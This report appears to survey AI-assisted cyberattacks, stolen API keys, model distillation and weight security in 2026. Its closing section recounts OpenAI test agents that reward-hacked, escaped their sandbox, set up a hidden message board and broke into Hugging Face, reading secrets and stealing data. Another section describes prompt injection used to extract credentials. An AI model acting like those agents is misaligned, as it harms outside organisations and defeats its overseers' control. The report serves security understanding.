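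Attackers looking for money used ARTEX against financial institutions in South Korea and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people, according to the FBI. Greig reported that investigators had also linked ARTEX to attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks had caused national scandals in both countries.

Other governments have described similar attacks without tying each one to a particular framework. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers five confirmed attacks by AI agents on Swiss organisations, four of them successful. Two of the successful attacks hit operators of critical infrastructure, though neither caused major disruption. The Swiss authorities mentioned ARTEX only as an example of the software available. Italy's incident response team observed agents breaking into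 a large number of systems within a few hours.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

By mid-November, some of the public alarm about ARTEX went beyond the evidence. A post about ARTEX by the FBI's Dallas office drew more than five million views during a series of US outages that affected Microsoft's services, air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to ARTEX. The causes that officials or companies had identified were separate technical failures, such as the faulty networking equipment that halted flights.

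The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more measured account on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and ARTEX was the most prominent of the six frameworks it named. But the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, including passwords left in stored code, badly configured systems and services with no login check. The NCSC believed that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

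Old weaknesses can still become more dangerous, because many organisations had been safe only because nobody had looked for them. Suppose an organisation has 500 systems facing the internet and has left five unprotected. A human intruder who has time to examine 20 systems at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the five. Agents that examine all 500 can find every one. If the organisation repairs four of the five, the human intruder's chance falls to 4%, but the agents can still find the last one. Good practice helps against both, but against agents it has to be almost complete. The NCSC similarly said that a forgotten key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but attackers can now find it in minutes.

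*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case Google's researchers found, in which an attacker had left a server exposed to the internet. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several models. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the old and new code to find the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it with no person involved. The configuration file contained comments in Russian, and the victims appeared to include French media, entertainment and education websites. Installing the patch, another piece of standard advice, still protects a website from this attack, but the owner has less time to do it. Experts already knew that patches can reveal flaws to attackers, but Google said that this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation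 of flaws without a person in the loop.

Google also saw criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups using ARTEX and similar frameworks, and found one Chinese state-linked group building its own framework. Google said the frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to detect. It expected later versions to be stealthier.

Public records support the claim that AI is doing more of the work in attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of published reports, lists 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI did some of the attack work itself, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 80 attacks in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 (45%). These totals depend on what companies and governments chose to investigate and publish. The quality of the evidence also varies, and only 57 of the 289 entries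 since 2023 rest on reports from two or more independent publishers.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes can do more harm. An attacker whose agent sends a thousand useless requests loses a little money, but a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly disconnects a working system may harm patients. Defenders therefore have more reason to keep a person in charge, which slows them down.

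Repairs also take time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. An agent may find a flaw overnight, but the owner may need weeks to test a repair and install it without interrupting anything important. Even a defender who finds the flaw first still has to finish the repair before an attacker finds it too.

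Defenders also have advantages. They can examine their own code and networks without breaking in, and they can run attack software against themselves before anyone else does. The FBI recommends this kind of automated testing, which was ARTEX's stated purpose. One fix from a software maker can also protect every customer who installs it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the balance between attackers and defenders is more mixed than the headlines suggest. They point out that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, and argue that AI does not yet give attackers a way into organisations with sound basic security.

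An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) casts some doubt on that last claim. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers could not expect the same help. The experiment suggests that later attacks will depend less on old weaknesses and poor security than those of autumn 2026 did, though it does not show that criminals can break into a real company this way today.

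Current evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage over organisations that have neglected basic security, and there are enough of these to give attackers plenty of targets. In the longer term, the outcome depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities AI finds and when attackers obtain models as capable as those in AISI's experiment. That timing depends largely on open-weight models.

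### Kimi K3 and the case for open release

Kimi K3 is a large model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot made it available to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

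The evaluators used two main tests. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and gets some credit for partial progress. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had completed. A human expert would need about 20 hours to carry out that attack. The table combines figures from Woodward and Rogoyski and from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

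| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average point reached in the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it was ahead of the previous best open-weight model, which had scored 24% on ExploitBench. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulated attack was easier than a real one would be. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that nobody was defending it. Ten attempts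 is also a very small sample, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%.

In one respect, though, the table makes Kimi K3 look further behind than it was for an attacker. The evaluators had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer could not do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

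The main objection to publishing such a model is that nobody can take it back. Users can also remove whatever safeguards it has. The assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and those days were the last opportunity to act on it. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. A licence lets a company sue a business that breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal gang. ARTEX was also impossible to recall, though on a smaller scale, since its developer could delete the original but not the copies.

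Kimi K3's size provides some protection against misuse. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could watch for abuse. A well-funded group can avoid such checks by buying or renting the hardware.

Moonshot tried a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October the company said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). In principle this is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because removing a refusal does not give the model an ability it lacks. But the first independent results, which AISI published on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), showed that the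 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and needed no jailbreak. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). The curbs may still have had some effect, since the model might have done even better without them.

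Supporters of open release also have strong arguments, including that it makes countries less dependent on foreign governments. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states keep open-weight models as one hedge against another cutoff, because no foreign government can switch off a copy running on their own computers. The hedge is incomplete, since these states still depend on companies such as Moonshot to publish newer models.

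Open weights also help with defence and research. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models when defending itself against OpenAI's agents in July. AISI acknowledges the benefits for private use and safety research alongside its warnings.

The ARTEX attackers mostly chose inexpensive DeepSeek models and exploited old weaknesses, so keeping Kimi K3 closed would probably have prevented few of their attacks. That weakens the case against openly releasing any one model of this ability. But the attackers also valued the absence of safeguards, which open release makes permanent. A stronger open model would let them attack better-protected organisations, still without safeguards.

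Much therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar estimate from the research group Epoch AI. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a provider's protections. Defenders who can get access to the closed models can use them during those months to find and repair security flaws.

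## Stolen access, copied models and stolen weights

Attackers who want a stronger model than the open-weight ones need access to a hosted model. If the provider has banned them or doesn't serve them, they can use a stolen API key. A rival developer with access to a hosted model can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model. Stolen keys are the best documented of these problems, partly because the owner eventually gets a bill. Providers can find distillation in their records but still have to work out who is behind it. The owner of stolen weights may never notice the theft, because copying them leaves the original in place.

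### How keys leak

According to Anthropic, resellers of stolen access most often get it from customers who accidentally exposed their keys. A programmer may leave a key in published code, a phone app or a website, where criminals constantly look for them. The security company Truffle Security found more than 9,000 working key pairs for Amazon's cloud service exposed publicly (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). Not all of these would give access to an AI model, but a cloud account can include AI services alongside storage and computing.

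Thieves can try a stolen key almost immediately. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) described an experiment with decoy servers that held fake Amazon credentials. Over six days, one operator took 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to use the credentials on the cheapest text-generating model in Amazon's AI service. An owner who reads a warning an hour later cannot prevent the first charges, which is a good reason to follow the FBI's advice to cancel stolen credentials automatically.

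Deleting an exposed key from public view does not make it safe either. LiteLLM is a free program that connects developers' software to many different models. In May 2026 the company behind it accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October an attacker used the key to gain control of the project's code and distributed a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. That version was available for only about two hours, but the security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, since one organisation's automated systems may download the same program many times. Within four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version,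 the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

### What a stolen key is worth

The security company Sysdig dates the first reports of this trade, which it calls LLMjacking, to May 2024. The work is now split between thieves who collect keys and resellers who pool them. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, summarises a Google report of 2 November on one such reseller, Jet Night, whose "unlimited" plan costs around $60 a month. An attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests with stolen keys in under eight hours. In the cases Google handled, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and some organisations lost $1 million before they cut off access.

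Resellers can charge so little because the victims pay for the computing. A reseller charging $60 a month would need almost 1,700 subscribers to collect the $100,000 that a victim can lose in a day. Victims' losses are therefore a poor measure of how much the criminals earn.

The resellers' customers can become victims too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software it gave them stole their Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers. Other thieves set up similar websites and kept their malware running on victims' computers, so when a victim replaced a stolen key, the thieves received the new one too.

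Instead of selling a stolen key, a thief can use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Using a stolen key also helps hide the thief, because the provider's records attribute the requests to the key's owner. GTG-50029, the activist who broke into at least 14 organisations, used only stolen keys for a month and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic eventually identified the campaign.

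Criminals have also automated the search for keys. Amazon's decoy servers recorded agents running ARTEX and searching for keys in AI applications exposed to the internet, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes the targets as gateways, programs that hold an organisation's keys to several models in one place. Since some groups run ARTEX on stolen keys, they can use the keys found in one search to run the next. The decoys recorded attempts, so they could not show how many real organisations lost keys. The security company Bitsight also found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, according to Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

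### GTG-50020 and the unreleased Claude model

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole credentials from a company that supplies AI services, including working keys to several providers' models. The company had an automated system for evaluating software in a sandbox. The attacker used prompt injection, planting malicious instructions in material that the system would process, and the system output the credentials it held. GTG-50020 had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies, and had demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data.

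The attacker immediately switched to the stolen keys and used them to continue attacking their owner, as well as unrelated targets. A further campaign hit roughly thirty AI companies in about four days by repeating the approach that had already worked, with small changes for each company. This shows how fast the attacker could work, but Anthropic did not say how many of the thirty lost keys.

The attacker's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen times to reach it and failed each time, and Anthropic said nobody had broken into its own systems. Outside evaluators and suppliers often receive early access to models, and a provider's own defences don't protect keys that those companies hold. If an attempt had succeeded, the attacker could have used the model until Anthropic noticed, but would not have obtained the weights.

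### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer sends a collection of questions or tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves its answers. Language models write in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step they assign a probability to every token that could come next. The developer trains a second model, the student, to assign higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher chose. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability *p*, the error for that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and 0.8 gives about 0.2. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over the saved answers. If this goes well, the student also gets better at tasks that were not in the collection.

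The student learns from the teacher's answers and never receives its weights. It can pick up the teacher's mistakes, as well as its methods of solving problems and habits of using tools. It cannot learn a fact that neither appears in the answers nor follows from them, and a small student may be unable to match a much larger teacher however many examples it is trained on.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Traces are especially valuable for distillation because they show how the teacher reached its result. Google and Anthropic now give users summaries instead of the full traces, and people who want to copy their models try to get the originals.

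Much distillation is uncontroversial, and developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Taiwanese report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's terms for R1 also allow others to distil it.

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Classifiers and account checks cannot, because they stay with the provider. Refusals could carry over in part if the saved answers included many of them, but a company collecting solutions to programming tasks has little reason to keep refusals. The distilled model's developer can add its own safeguards, but might not.

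Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the saved answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a provider cannot prevent the danger just by blocking questions about weapons and hacking. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim. A good independent test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which had been trained on the original model's answers.

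### The campaigns against Claude and Gemini

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, and it switched its efforts to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The numbers in the September report are much larger. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company, with a daily average calculated from those totals.

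| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

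Alibaba's total is the largest Anthropic has measured for a distillation campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports an earlier letter in which Anthropic gave a lower figure of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. According to Anthropic, Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request, and used the results to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

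Some of the exchanges served other purposes. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected and to grade other models' answers. Alibaba also used Claude to research the design of its own models. The totals therefore measure how heavily the companies used Claude, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from it.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some forwarded requests contained secrets, and one made to DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database. A customer evaluating Kimi through Moonshot's website could also have been evaluating Claude without knowing it, a problem that testing downloaded weights avoids.

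Distillation campaigns and the trade in stolen keys use some of the same suppliers. The companies running these campaigns reached Claude through proxy services, which opened thousands of accounts with false identities and also used stolen cards and keys. Some of these services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, so a company can obtain Claude's answers for training without having an account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such conversations, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company.

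Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described similar attempts in February. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt as it was happening and protected the full reasoning traces. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, not just in China. It thought they posed little risk to ordinary users, who still receive the same service, and more to the companies that develop models.

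On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the accusations in a joint notice that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The news site MeriTalk reports that the notice listed versions of Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok among the targets. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also thought that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

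### The replies from China

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours, as 林 notes. None of the six companies in the American notice responded immediately, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry.

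China's Commerce Ministry replied more fully to earlier accusations about Kimi K3 in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that there was no legal basis for sanctions. It argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that American companies had also distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry denied the practice while defending it as common in both countries.

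The argument about timing is weak, because distillation can happen quickly and MiniMax switched to a new Claude model in a day. The ministry's request for evidence is more reasonable. Anthropic says it identified Moonshot partly from details attached to requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff, but outsiders cannot examine its records. The American agencies' agreement is further evidence, though they may have relied partly on what the companies told them. Based on the available evidence, these laboratories probably used Claude on a large scale, but it is not established that their models would have been much worse without it. Calling distillation the core of their strategy would require showing that.

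### Theft, breach of terms or competition

Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft and a breach of its terms of service. The second description is easier to defend, since a customer who accepts terms that forbid distillation and then does it has broken an agreement. "Theft" usually means that the owner no longer has what was taken, whereas here the provider loses some of its lead over competitors but still has its model and has often been paid for the answers. According to 林, Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Bloomberg that his company also uses distillation to improve its models, and that he objected to rivals using it without permission to shorten their research and then charging less.

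Critics regard this as a company defending its market. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Fortune (2026) asked how to distinguish theft from standard practice, and noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. In July, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, defended learning from other models but said that people who break contracts or violate privacy should be held accountable.

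Huang's distinction fits the evidence well. Using stolen cards, false identities or other people's API keys is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Forwarding customers' secrets to a foreign company without telling them is wrong even if no training follows. Training on answers that a company obtained honestly is much closer to ordinary competition, even when it breaches a contract. The law is unsettled. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, notes that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, although Anthropic has asked the government for help.

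The risk of misuse depends less on how the law classifies the copying than on what happens to the copy. Several of the accused laboratories publish their models' weights, so an ability taken from a closed model can end up in files that anyone can download.

Providers can make copying harder. After Fable's cyber safeguards made its answers less useful, Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff considered their safeguards weaker. One company's precautions can therefore shift copying to another company's models. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which it had released only to selected users. The American agencies also advise developers to alter the answers they give suspected distillers, but customers suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

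### Five levels of security for weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imperfect copy. The most widely used guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues and published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including through stolen passwords, software flaws, tampered equipment, physical break-ins and bribery of staff. It also proposes five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

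| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
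| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A laboratory can make theft harder by keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 32 days to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3. The limit gives defenders time to notice the theft, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying off a storage drive.

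Laboratories have said more about which attackers they prepare for than about where they stand on RAND's scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That aim roughly matches level 3 but falls short of it on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale and recommends levels from 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. Recommending a level does not show that a company has reached it. Both statements predate the models of 2026, which a state would have far more reason to steal.

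By early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed. The best-known leak was in 2023, when someone with access to the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model breached Meta's trust by posting them online. Meta had sent the weights to approved researchers, and the model was not the strongest of its time. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks. This is mildly reassuring, but a spy would try to leave no trace, and a laboratory that discovered a theft might not announce it.

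Thieves have stolen less famous models. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had handled several such cases in one quarter. The victims were technology, healthcare and media firms in North America and Europe, and they lost prompts and source code as well as their own models. One group stole a healthcare company's model and drug research and threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

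### Research know-how

A competitor or foreign state may gain more from learning how a laboratory builds its models than from stealing one that will soon be out of date. RAND extended its framework to this kind of knowledge in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which identifies 44 routes in nine categories by which an outsider could obtain the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Such knowledge exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough to reveal it. Limits on the flow of data can delay the theft of a file of several terabytes but do little to protect a few lines of code.

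Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. They again propose five levels of security. The lowest two mostly extend normal company security, while the third adds formal classification, separated networks and checks on insiders. The top two, meant to defend against highly capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and need government help.

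These measures would also slow the laboratory's own research, because scientists improve each other's work by talking about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which discoveries deserve such protection. They leave laboratories to weigh the value and possible misuse of each discovery against the drawbacks of protecting it. A laboratory that guards everything at the highest level may work too slowly to keep its lead, and no security measure can stop a competitor from discovering the same idea independently.

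## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to attack it. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises inside a sandbox that should have had no internet connection, and they got out while looking for ways to pass. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

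### The test and its missing safeguards

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. Developers run such tests to learn how much harm a model could do and which safeguards it needs before release.

A model that refuses to hack gets a low score on a test of hacking ability, however capable it is. OpenAI therefore switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, and used versions of its models that refused less often. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that help restrain OpenAI's commercial agents.

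Safety therefore depended heavily on the sandbox. Agents inside it had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet to download that software, which made it a possible way out of the sandbox.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

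### Two months of warnings

The behaviour first appeared in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking for a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board between agents that were meant to work separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

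OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the people who later led the response in July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
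| 4 to 5 July | Heavy use by agents put Artifactory out of service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, repaired the known weaknesses and rebuilt it, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described these as signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend, because responders had already linked the activity to the test and seen how the agents were communicating.

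The repairs in early July changed the software but not the models. The research model had trained during weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages, but the model's agents soon found another way to leave new ones.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet again and started a second message board. On 9 July they took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox and exploited further weaknesses in Artifactory to gain wider internet access. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform remained secure.

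The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one of the machines running those programs. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

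The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its staff messaging system. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

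Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. It then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model, after the safeguards on hosted models had blocked the work. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible.

Neither company knew at first that OpenAI's models were behind the break-in. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking OpenAI's network. Axios notes that the agents read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in,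 and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but it came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to link its models to the intrusion.

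### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the program cannot detect cheating, training strengthens cheating too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and it received a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the computer system became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs.

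An experiment at Anthropic supports this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the researchers had concentrated the faulty tasks, the experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but not how much rewarded cheating it would take in a normal training run.

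It is less clear what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that they had gone there to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later reported that most of the agents already had the correct flag by cheating, but had inferred from public material about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. If so, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

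Another cause was the agents' persistence. They rarely gave up, and their training had given them little reason to. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The effects of difficulty and reasoning time are hard to separate, because an agent that quickly solves a task has no reason to keep searching.

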